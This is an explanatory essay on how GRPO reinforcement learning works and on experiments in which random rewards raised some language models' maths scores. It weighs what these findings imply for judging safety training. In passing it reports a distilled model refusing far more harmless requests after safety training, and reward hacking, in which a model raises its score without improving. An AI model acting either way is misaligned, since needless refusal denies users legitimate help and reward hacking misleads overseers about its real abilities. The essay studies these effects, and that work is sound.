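# Crediting the reward: what gains from random rewards imply for alignment training

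## What a reward does in training, and the claim at issue

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its outputs a numerical score, called the reward, and making high-scoring outputs more likely. Companies that build large language models use it late in development to improve a model's mathematics and programming and to make the model refuse dangerous requests. A good part of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, is about deciding which responses should score well and what should do the scoring. This work rests on the assumption that a model's behaviour after training results from what was rewarded. Experiments since 2025 have put this assumption in doubt, because some language models got better at mathematics when rewards were assigned at random.

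During pretraining, developers adjust a language model's parameters so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of writing. The resulting model defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt, which researchers call the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the algorithm described below, started with a model already trained on code and continued its pretraining for 500 billion tokens, including 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from the web. It then fine-tuned the model on 776,000 problems with worked solutions to imitate. By the time reinforcement learning starts, a model already tends to solve a type of problem in one way and seldom in another, and it refuses some requests and answers others. These behaviours, with the probability of each, make up the pretraining prior.

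In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own response and gets a score, with no worked solution to imitate. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the scoring, usually giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The gains can be very large. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with rewards only for correct answers and for using the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

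### One step of GRPO

Most of the experiments at issue use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One step begins when the policy generates several responses, or rollouts, to the same prompt; the DeepSeekMath team drew 64 per question. A program or a second model then gives each response a reward. Next, the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

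A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and G is the number of responses in the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines an advantage as the amount by which an action beats the average action in the same situation. GRPO estimates that average from the other responses to the prompt, whereas the older algorithm PPO uses a second network to predict it. The optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more probable and those of responses with a negative advantage less probable. Clipping limits this change by removing the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a fixed ratio of its old value in one round of updates, and a penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference copy of itself.

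Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6 and the group has four responses, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1.

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out 60 and 42, adds them, answers 102 | 1 | +1 | more probable |
| Works out 60 and 42, adds them wrongly, answers 92 | 0 | −1 | less probable |
| Answers 96 with no working | 0 | −1 | less probable |
| Answers 102 with no working | 1 | +1 | more probable |

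The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Only the differences within the group count. Rewards of 10, 0, 0 and 10 would give the same advantages. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the one success would get about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four responses earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing. The signal is also coarse, because every token in a response carries the advantage of the whole response. The lucky guess in the last row therefore gets the same push per token as the sound calculation in the first. The correct multiplication in the second row becomes less probable, along with the faulty sum that follows it.

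*DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of several training methods in one form. For each token of a response, the update is a coefficient multiplied by the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that token more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The direction depends on the model and the text, and the reward affects the update only through the coefficient. In the simplest version of GRPO, with a single update per batch and no drift penalty, the coefficient is the advantage. A reward of 1 is therefore a number used to scale an update computed from text the model itself wrote, and it contains neither a description of multiplication nor the answer 102.

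Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* made the related point in alignment theory that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and should not be read as a statement of the agent's goal. *DeepSeek-R1* states the standard view, that the reward "decides the direction of RL optimization". These views conflict less than they seem to, because the reward does decide the direction, but only among responses that the policy happened to sample.

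Training cannot reward a response that the model never produces. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by training several models to produce a particular film quotation, with a reward only for the whole quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5 percent of samples before training and 99.9 percent after. Qwen3-1.7B went from about 0.5 percent to 10 percent. Qwen3-8B did not produce it in 10,000 samples before training, and still did not produce it after. The way responses are grouped helps explain why small differences at the start matter so much. If a response succeeds with probability p, a group of G responses contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this is about 25 percent when p is 3.5 percent and about 4 percent when p is 0.5 percent. In nearly all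 the other groups, every response fails, so every advantage is zero.

*DeepSeekMath* suggests that the same limit applies in ordinary mathematics training. Reinforcement learning made the model's most frequent answer correct more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct. The model could apparently already produce the right answers, and training made them more common.

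This limit applies to all-or-nothing rewards, though, and is weaker with partial credit. When Clay and colleagues scored responses by their similarity to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50 percent.

### Reward and reward content

The four rewards in the table came from checking the answers against 102. Four tosses of a fair coin give the same sequence, 1, 0, 0, 1, one time in sixteen, and the advantages, directions and update are then the same too. A reward that tracks correctness and a random one can therefore be told apart only over many groups. The checker consistently gives positive advantages to correct answers, whereas the coin gives any response a positive advantage as often as a negative one.

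Reward content is the information that a reward carries about which responses have the property the designer intends. The reward itself is only a number, and a run can have plenty of reward with no content. Content also depends on the designer's intention. A program that rewards any answer inside the required box gives full information about formatting but none, at least directly, about mathematics. A random reward, drawn independently of the prompt and the response, is the clearest example of a reward without content. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects newsletter article by one of the researchers behind the coin-toss result, identifies it as the only reward in that work whose advantages do not depend on what the model writes.

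*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with random rewards raised the score of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for training with rewards for correct answers. This is surprising because the advantages of a random reward average to zero, so one would expect training on it to produce no improvement. The effect depended heavily on the model, and random rewards often brought no gain in two other model families, Llama and OLMo.

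### The argument

If that result holds, it raises a question about every behaviour developers train the same way, including those meant to make models safe.

1. Some of the gains that follow reinforcement learning survive when researchers remove the reward's content.
2. Those gains must come from what remains, namely the optimizer and the pretraining prior on which it acts.
3. Developers train safety behaviours with the same algorithms.
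4. So a safety behaviour seen after training is not, without a control run, evidence that the design of the reward worked.

A control run repeats the training with one component changed, here the reward. The first premise claims only that gains from random rewards exist, not that they are common, so one well-documented model family is enough to support it. The Interconnects article notes that such academic experiments use far less computing power than the leading laboratories put into reinforcement learning, and its author expects training at that larger scale to teach models new behaviours.

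The second premise works by elimination, so it needs a complete list of what remains, and its list omits the prompts chosen for the training run. Clay and colleagues reproduced the gain from random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a narrow set of mathematics prompts, but with a broad set of conversational prompts the model improved minimally on one mathematics test and got worse on another. Prompts determine which of the model's habits the optimizer can act on, so the premise should count them as part of the training that a control run holds fixed. Accounts also differ on what the optimizer does to those habits. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which they think favours behaviours that are already common, while *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the updates as acting mainly on policy entropy, meaning how spread out the model's responses are.

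Developers use the same algorithms for safety. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with GRPO on both mathematics, where a rule checked the answers, and safety, where the reward came from a separate model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. The later steps of the algorithm do not depend on where the reward came from. *AlphaAlign* (2025) makes safety training even more like mathematics training. It defines alignment as refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones, and trains for this with verifiable rewards. Qwen2.5-Math gained from random rewards because they amplified a useful habit it already had. Whether a given model has a comparable habit of refusing is an empirical question, so the third premise establishes only that safety could behave like mathematics, which is all the conclusion requires.

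In a typical safety result, a developer trains a model on harmful requests with a reward for safe responses, and afterwards the model refuses more of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report several such results in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, GRPO training lowered the rate of harmful responses from 35.1 to 27.7 percent in Qwen3-8B, and from 52.3 to 18.8 percent in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs).

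The fall may not be due entirely to the safety reward. Qwen3-8B already responded safely to about two thirds of the requests, so training that merely strengthened this habit could also have lowered the rate. The paper's main comparisons set GRPO against supervised methods and other optimizers. None of them runs GRPO with noise in place of the safety score, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall is due to the score.

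The distilled model is harder for the sceptic to explain. It started out giving harmful responses slightly more than half the time, so a drift towards existing habits is less likely to account for so large a fall. But the same training raised its refusals of harmless requests from 0.4 to 25.6 percent, which suggests that it improved partly by refusing more in general. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, harmful responses on another test, StrongREJECT, rose from 8.3 to 32.0 percent after GRPO. Results that differ this much between models are difficult to attribute to the reward alone.

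An observation supports an explanation to the extent that the explanation makes it more likely than rival explanations do. A rise in refusals therefore gives considerable support to the reward's design if a random reward would have left refusals unchanged, but none if a random reward would have produced the same rise. A developer needs the control run to know which is true. The safety behaviour may be real in either case, and its source does not matter to a user who cares only whether the model refuses. It matters to a designer who plans to use the same reward on the next model, because that model will have a different pretraining prior.

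The argument does not support the much stronger conclusion, sometimes drawn from the same experiments, that reward design does not matter, and the evidence is against it. Rewards for correct answers beat random ones even in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they were the only rewards that brought significant gains in the OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested. On a single competition problem, Clay and colleagues raised a model's success rate from 3.9 to 10.2 percent with an all-or-nothing reward, and to 92.2 percent with a reward that gave credit for intermediate steps. A reward's content can also do harm. DeepSeek's developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because they found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the designers wanted. A model can exploit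 a reward in this way only if the reward's content is shaping what it learns. *Spurious Rewards*, which reported the coin-toss result, itself draws the modest conclusion. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML recommends that future studies include runs with uninformative or misleading rewards as "diagnostic controls".

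## The experiments in which noise replaced the reward

Shao and colleagues obtained the coin-toss result by repeating one training run several times, each time with a different rule for assigning rewards. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and trained it with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of maths problems with known answers. At each step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 64 problems, and the optimizer made eight successive updates from those 1,024 responses. A run of 300 steps took about a day on eight graphics processors. The researchers left out the usual drift penalty because it would have complicated their analysis.

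The main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in subjects such as algebra, calculus and number theory. Before training, the model answered 49.4 percent of them correctly.

### The five rewards

Every reward was either 0 or 1. The table gives the rule for each reward and the change in the MATH-500 score, in percentage points, after 300 steps.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain |
|---|---|---|
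| Ground truth | its answer is correct | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | its answer matches a most common answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains a non-empty answer box | +13.8 |

Of the rewards below the first row, only the random reward carries no information. A majority vote is often right, so it gives indirect information about correctness. The format reward carries information about how to score well on the test, because the model's standard instructions ask for the final answer in a box, and before training about a fifth of its responses contained no answer that the scoring program could read.

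The incorrect-label reward is the hardest to classify. The researchers kept only the problems on which the model's majority vote was wrong, then rewarded responses that reached the same wrong answer. They suggest this could still help because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reward reinforces much sound working, and because a response must state a readable answer to match any label. The run also used a smaller set of problems than the ground-truth run, so the two differed in their prompts as well as their rewards. The gain is evidence that training can tolerate wrong labels, but not that it can work without an informative reward.

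Random rewards also raised the score at probabilities other than 0.5. Runs that rewarded each response with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 gained roughly 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds, while a probability of zero changed nothing. The gain at 0.001 is particularly odd because almost all the text the model generated in that run had no effect on its parameters. With 16 responses to each problem, the chance that any of them earned a reward was about 1.6 percent, so on average only one of the 64 problems in each step contributed to the update. For that problem, the rewarded response had an advantage of about +3.9 and the other fifteen about −0.26 each.

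### How far the result extends

Most of the rewards brought large gains within 50 steps, but the random reward was slower. At step 150, the random-reward run had reached 65.0 percent and the format run 71.4. By step 300, random rewards were ahead, at about 71 percent to 63, so the ranking of the weaker rewards depends on when training stops. The reported gains also differ between versions of the work. The Interconnects article, written when the results first appeared, gave 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for ground truth. The abstract that Shao and colleagues revised in February 2026 keeps the higher figures in the table above. The five-point difference between versions is a reason to treat any single figure as approximate.

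The researchers repeated the runs on other models, where most rewards brought little or no gain. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0 percent and gained 15.5 points with ground truth. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, started at 36.8 percent and gained 7.4 and 7.2 points with two of the informative rewards. The nine remaining results for these two models, which include both random-reward runs, range from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 11.5. Even within the Qwen family, the random reward was the least dependable. In the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, it was the only reward that didn't bring clear improvements at both sizes tested.

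Two published methods that train with very little supervision followed the same pattern. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority vote on the test questions, and the other trains on a single solved problem. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others. *Mirage or Method?*, which compares such results across models and tasks, attributes the difference to whether the pretrained model can already solve the task given several attempts.

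Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained much less from rewards other than ground truth on a newer test. On AIME 2024, ground-truth training added 15.3 points, while format, incorrect-label and random rewards each added about 10. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after every model in the study was released, ground truth had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each AIME paper has only 30 questions, and the researchers warn that differences below about two points may mean nothing, but the near-disappearance of a ten-point gain is too large a change to dismiss for that reason.

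Shao and colleagues suggest that the newer questions are further from what the model learned in pretraining, so spurious rewards have less of that learning to draw out. Another possible explanation is contamination, which means that the older questions were in the pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found steady gains on freshly generated arithmetic problems only with accurate rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation*, however, offers a model of how spurious rewards could also help without contamination.

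### The habit that became more common

Shao and colleagues read the model's answers and found a likely candidate for the habit that random rewards amplify. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short Python program, followed it with the line "output: 10.816653826391969", and then gave the correct answer, 3√13. The model had no way to run the program, so it had generated the output itself, correctly.

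The researchers call this code reasoning. Before any training, the model used it in 65.0 percent of its MATH-500 responses. Those responses were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for responses in words alone. (One table in the paper gives 35.0 instead of 28.0, but only 28.0 is consistent with the overall score of 49.4.) Code reasoning became more common during training with weak and spurious rewards. In most of these runs, its share of responses reached about 90 percent within the first 15 steps. With random rewards, it rose more gradually, to as much as 95.6 percent.

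In the ground-truth run, the use of code also jumped at first, but then declined as the model became more accurate when reasoning in words. Shao and colleagues tracked the problems on which the model changed method between the start and step 150. The table below converts their percentages into the net number of additional problems solved, out of 500.

| Method before and after training | Random: problems | Random: net change in solved | Ground truth: problems | Ground truth: net change in solved |
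|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, then code | 268 | −9 | 165 | +14 |
| Words, then code | 142 | +64 | 72 | +36 |
| Code, then words | 57 | +7 | 160 | +32 |
| Words, then words | 33 | +16 | 103 | +62 |
| All | 500 | +78 | 500 | +144 |

In the random run, 64 of the 78 additional solutions came from problems on which the model had switched from words to code. Where it used code both times, it did slightly worse than before. This is what one would expect if noise led the model to use an existing method more often but no more effectively. In the ground-truth run, the switch to code accounted for only a quarter of the improvement. The largest part came from problems that the model answered in words both times, so rewards for correct answers seem to have improved its reasoning in words. By step 150, its use of code had fallen to fewer than half of the problems, which Shao and colleagues read as a sign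 that the model was learning something real.

Averaged over the rewards that changed the model's method, the switch from words to code accounts for 58.3 percent of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 78.7 percent in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. These shares describe where the improvement occurred but do not prove that the switch caused it. If the model had used code 95.6 percent of the time with the accuracy of each method unchanged, its score would have risen only to about 59 percent. It reached 71 percent, so something besides the choice of method must also have improved.

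The researchers tried several interventions to test whether this correlation was causal. The simplest was to make every response begin with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4 to 64.4 percent and that of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.2 to 60.4. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent, and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6 to 22.2. The researchers then trained models with a reward for any response containing the word "python". After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99 percent of its answers, and its score rose by at least as much as it had with the prompt. Other models improved little. So using more code does raise scores, but only in models that are good at using code.

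Discouraging code gave less clear results. In these runs, a response earned the reward only if it satisfied the original rule and contained no Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which fits the code-reasoning explanation. But the incorrect-label reward still brought as large a gain on MATH-500 as before, though a smaller one on harder tests, and the ground-truth reward also continued to work. Code reasoning therefore cannot be the only source of the gains.

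Training can also change how often a model repeats itself. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and they also improved with a reward that only penalised responses in which some string occurred more than ten times. The paper reports no test that combines the random reward with a ban on Python, and it is hard to see how such a test could be clean, because the combined reward would depend on whether a response used Python. For random rewards, the case for code reasoning therefore rests on the switching data and the other interventions.

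OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo2-7B further trained on worked examples, wrote code in 98.0 percent of its answers, but it was right only 21.0 percent of the time with code, compared with 40.0 percent without. Format and incorrect-label rewards made it worse. When the researchers added the ban on Python, the same two rewards improved it by 8.9 and 5.5 points. Making a model's dominant habit more common helps only if the habit is a good one, and a random reward does nothing to ensure that.

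### Was the starting score too low?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers had measured gains against badly measured starting scores. For seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, they compared the reported scores of the untrained models with those in official releases and standardised evaluations. Most of the papers reported markedly lower starting scores. Some models scored worse after training than their untrained versions had in a better test. The critics attribute the discrepancies to mundane causes, such as unsuitable prompts, poor sampling settings and programs that fail to find the answer in a response. They argue that training that mainly teaches a model to cope with these problems has not taught it to reason.

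The critics prefer a baseline of 64.3 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, compared with 49.4 in *Spurious Rewards*. Their figure comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a study of evaluation practice that Prabhu co-wrote. Two other papers independently report 63.6 and 64.8, as Chandak and colleagues point out in the discussion under *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, the LessWrong version of the critique. Measured from 64.3, the random-reward gain shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, the ground-truth gain falls to 14.2, and the format run ends about a point below the baseline.

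This subtraction compares scores from two different test set-ups. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that a better set-up might also raise the trained models' scores by 15 points, in which case the gains would stand. Chandak and colleagues agreed that all the models should ideally be re-evaluated in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The commenter concluded that the original papers provided insufficient evidence for their claims.

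Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts before training, and its score ranged from 49.4 percent, with its default prompt, to 68.8. They then trained it with each prompt. Three of the runs, which had started at 49.4, 55.8 and 63.2, finished at similar levels. A better prompt thus raised the starting score much more than the final one, roughly as the critics' subtraction assumes. If the random-reward run followed this pattern, its true gain with a good prompt would be seven or eight points.

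### Placeholder text in place of training

The prompt that gave 68.8 percent was meaningless placeholder text, beginning "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet", followed by the problem. The Spurious Rewards team reported in a separate post that, with no training, this prompt scored 19.4 points higher than the default prompt and beat every sensible prompt they tried. Three hundred steps of training on random rewards, tested with the default prompt, produced a score only about two points higher than the placeholder text did without training. On a test of 500 questions, chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size.

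The filler's higher score does not appear to come simply from the model putting its answers where the scoring program could find them. The share of readable answers rose only from 78.9 percent with the default prompt to 84.1 percent with the filler. The prompt from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* gave more readable answers, 93.1 percent, but its score of 61.6 was lower than the filler's. If unreadable answers counted as wrong, the model was correct on about 63 percent of its readable answers with the default prompt and about 82 percent with the filler.

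Nobody has a good explanation for why this particular filler text works, and the researchers note that other randomly chosen prompts do not always help. The filler left the model's parameters unchanged, so it cannot have taught the model any mathematics, yet it raised the score by 19.4 points. The score therefore measures both how much the model knows and how readily it uses that knowledge under one prompt. Random-reward training may have done something similar but made the change permanent, though the two need not work in the same way.

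### Does the gain repeat?

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) also questioned whether random rewards reliably improve the model at all. They reason that if rewards are random, an algorithm that follows the true gradient of expected reward should leave performance flat when averaged over several runs, so any systematic change must come from a shortcut in the algorithm.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems with four algorithms. Two of them, RLoo and REBEL, stay close to the true gradient. Both improved the model with ground-truth rewards and left its performance about the same with random ones. The other two, PPO and GRPO, use shortcuts such as clipping, and with random rewards they changed the model's performance considerably. The direction of the change was inconsistent, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed (the number that fixes all the chance events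 in a run) but made it worse with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices and no language model, GRPO drifted towards whichever choice had been more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the basic method from which the others derive, did not.

This conflicts in part with *Spurious Rewards*, in which random rewards with standard clipping gave consistent gains across several seeds. When the researchers removed clipping, the average gain disappeared, but some runs still reached high scores by luck. The two groups agree that the choice of algorithm matters and that GRPO tends to favour outputs that are already likely. They disagree about how often this tendency improves mathematical performance, and neither ran enough seeds to estimate the success rate precisely.

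The disagreement matters for anyone who uses a random reward as a control, because the comparison needs several runs with each reward. Suppose a developer trains one model with a carefully designed reward and another with noise, and the second does not improve. On Oertell and colleagues' evidence, that may be due only to an unlucky seed. If the single noise run does improve, the result is equally ambiguous, because the cause could be a steady bias of the algorithm or chance drift in that run.

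### What the objections leave standing

All the runs began with the same model and prompt, so the understated starting score affects every reward equally. It can make all the gains look too large, but it can't explain why ground truth finished 7.7 points ahead of random rewards, why its lead was clear on AIME 2025, or why random rewards failed in OLMo and Llama. The comparison between rewards is therefore more reliable than the size of the gains, although for the random reward its reliability is limited by the number of seeds.

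The 21.4 points are a change in one model's score on one test with an unfavourable prompt, and with a better prompt the change was probably a third as large, so the figure should not be quoted as an improvement in mathematical ability. Shao and colleagues have moved towards this reading. In their first version, of June 2025, they presented the random-reward gain as strong reasoning that training had elicited, but in the abstract of the version they presented at ICML in 2026 they warn that such gains may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

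The argument about alignment training starts from the premise that some gains survive the removal of the reward's content. This premise holds in a narrower form, since in one model family, replacing the reward with noise can raise a benchmark score by an amount that researchers would ordinarily have credited to the reward. The rise may not reflect any new ability, but the premise still holds because developers judge safety training by scores too. A refusal rate measured with a single prompt could rise for equally shallow reasons, and the developer would see the same improvement.

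## How the optimizer changes a model without an informative reward

When a coin toss decides each reward, GRPO makes some correct responses more probable and others less probable. It scores each response against its group's average, so about half of the responses lose the toss and become less probable. If the model is fairly accurate, most of these are correct, as are most of the responses that win. Shao and colleagues point out that random rewards therefore can't help simply because most of the rewarded responses are correct.

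The pushes also cancel for every other property of a response. Let A be a response's advantage and g the direction in which the parameters must move to make that response more probable. Without clipping, the first update from a batch is the average of A × g. A coin toss is independent of the response, so over many tosses this average equals the average of A times the average of g. That product is zero, even with a biased coin, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero.

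A gain could still arise in two ways. Clipping could make the average update nonzero, or the updates in a particular run could fail to cancel out because each run uses only one sequence of coin tosses. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes and why either would improve the model's answers.

### Clipping bias

GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch of responses, eight in Shao and colleagues' runs. As the model changes, its probability for a given token moves away from the probability it had when it wrote the response. Call the ratio of the new probability to the old one ρ. For each token, GRPO then maximises

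min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function replaces a ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε, and a ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. In these experiments ε was 0.2, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token has an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.3. The two terms are 1.3 and 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. Raising the ratio further would not change the minimum, so the token no longer contributes to the update. If the advantage is −1 instead, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.3, which still depends on the ratio, so the update still pushes the token's probability down.

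| Ratio ρ | Push if the advantage is positive | Push if the advantage is negative | Average push under a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | up | none | up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | up | down | zero |
| Above 1.2 | none | down | down |

Shao and colleagues call this average push the clipping bias. On the first of the eight updates, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping does nothing. These updates move some tokens' ratios past a limit, and on later updates the bias pulls them back.

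The rule affects common and rare tokens differently because no probability can exceed 1. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can't reach. It can cross only the lower limit, at 0.68, where the average push is upwards. Any token with a probability above about 0.83 can likewise cross only its lower limit. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.024 and 0.016, so a change of 0.004 is enough to reach either. Shao and colleagues argue that over many updates this favours whatever the model already tended to write, because common tokens get a net push upwards and rare tokens can't gain much in any one round.

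Their example shows how far each token can move but not how often it reaches a limit. According to the derivation in *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), the variance of a token's ratio after a small update is roughly proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the token's probability. By this rule, the ratio's standard deviation is about 6.5 times as large for the token with probability 0.02 as for the one with probability 0.85, so rare tokens hit the limits much more often. The measured exponent was 1.90, close to the predicted 2.

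The same analysis found that rare tokens dominated the update when Qwen2.5-7B had changed little since generating the responses. When it had changed more, clipping removed many of those tokens and common tokens dominated instead. Clipping bias should therefore be absent with a single update per batch and grow with the number of updates.

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. In one set of runs, they deleted clipping from the objective. In the others, they enlarged the batch for each update or shrank the batch of responses, so that the model made only one update per batch of responses and every ratio stayed at 1. With clipping, the model became more confident in its training responses, used code reasoning more often and gained about 21 points. Without clipping, the average token probability stayed roughly constant, and none of the three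 changes produced a reliable gain over 650 steps.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the experiment never compared a clipped run with an unclipped one that was both stable and had made as many updates. Making one update per batch removes clipping, but it also removes seven of every eight updates. After 650 steps, such a run had made only as many updates as the clipped run made in its first 81 or so steps, and even with clipping the random reward was slow to take effect. The runs that deleted clipping kept all their updates, but they were so erratic that some reached high scores by chance.

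In June 2025, Shao and colleagues conjectured that clipping bias explained the gains from random rewards, and left the exact mechanism to future work. Another group then published a direct challenge. In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues present clipping bias as the explanation.

### The case against clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025), Peter Chen and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems, with rewards set by a fair coin flip. They report matching the original settings except for the prompt. Contrary to the original results, runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could get worse.

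They also measured how often clipping occurred in this model. The upper limit was active on at most 0.2 percent of tokens at any point in training, and on about 0.1 percent on average. To gauge the effect on the learning signal, they split the objective into the part that would exist without clipping and the correction that the upper limit introduces, and compared their average sizes. For groups of 16 and responses of 4,096 tokens, the unclipped part was at least 17 times as large as the correction. They conclude that clipping bias is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal.

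However, the comparison ignores direction. The unclipped part has a random sign, so much of it cancels over many updates, while a bias accumulates. After n updates, steady pushes of size b have moved the model by nb, while random pushes of size 17b have typically moved it by 17b√n. The two are equal after 17², or 289, updates, and a 300-step run contains 2,400. This rough calculation overstates the effect of clipping, because it treats the whole correction as pointing one way. If the steady part were only a thousandth of the noise, which is closer to the share of tokens that clipping affected, it would need a million updates to match the noise, so the bound alone can't settle the question.

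The unclipped runs that improved are harder to explain by clipping. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training on random rewards. Around step 150, its gradients became enormous and its score fell sharply. The model also improved with clipping. In this case, the gain did not require clipping, though clipping was still useful for its original purpose of preventing oversized updates.

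Shao and colleagues had also seen unclipped runs reach high scores, so the two groups agree that such gains are possible but disagree about whether they are typical. This model's score is very sensitive to its prompt, so the difference in prompts may explain part of the disagreement, but neither paper tests that.

### What clipping does to entropy

Both groups found that clipping makes a model's output less varied. Shao and colleagues observed a rise in token probabilities. Peter Chen's team measured policy entropy, which fell steadily in the clipped runs and could rise in the unclipped ones. This result weakens the team's own argument from the small size of clipping's effect, because clipping about one token in a thousand was enough to reverse the direction of the entropy change.

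The entropy of the next-token distribution is the average of −log p over the tokens the model might write. The quantity −log p is called a token's surprise, and it is large for rare tokens. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how each limit affects this average. Under random rewards, the unclipped part of the update drops out of their first-order formula, which leaves

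change in entropy ∝ q_low (S_low − H) − q_high (S_high − H)

Here H is the entropy, q_low and q_high are the probabilities that a token lies beyond the lower or the upper limit, and S_low and S_high are the average surprise of the tokens found there. If those tokens are rarer than average, both brackets are positive. The upper limit then lowers entropy, because it stops rare tokens from becoming more common, and the lower limit raises it, because it stops rare tokens from becoming rarer. Park and colleagues show that this result depends on the policy putting most of its probability on a few tokens, as pretrained language models do. It need not hold for other policies.

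*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) attributes falling entropy partly to the lower limit, on the grounds that the limit cuts off downward pushes and so biases token probabilities upwards. This explanation leaves out which tokens the limit protects. If they are mostly rare, as Park and colleagues argue, protecting them keeps the output more varied. Their formula is also simplified, since it treats the model as a table of independent probabilities and omits AdamW, the algorithm that usually computes parameter changes in practice.

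Entropy can also change without clipping, through effects too small to appear in a first-order calculation. Peter Chen's team gives the example of a policy with two options, trained on random rewards without clipping. Its entropy falls on average if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824, and rises if the probability is higher. Any change to an evenly split policy makes it less even, which lowers its entropy. A policy that is nearly certain has little entropy left to lose, so random updates tend to make it more varied. The team uses this to explain why entropy rose in its unclipped runs.

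Lower entropy does not necessarily mean better answers, although several findings link the two. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes earlier work that fitted scores to the curve R = −a·exp(H) + b, in which the score R rises as the entropy H falls. Other researchers improved models by minimising entropy directly, without checking any answers. Park and colleagues regard falling entropy as the consistent driver of change under random rewards across many model families.

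But a model's most likely answer can be wrong. Suppose a model has two possible answers to each of two questions. It answers the first question correctly 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent of the time. If training raises the probability of the more likely answer to 90 percent on each question, accuracy rises to 90 percent on the first and falls to 10 percent on the second. Entropy drops by about half on both questions, but average accuracy stays at 50 percent.

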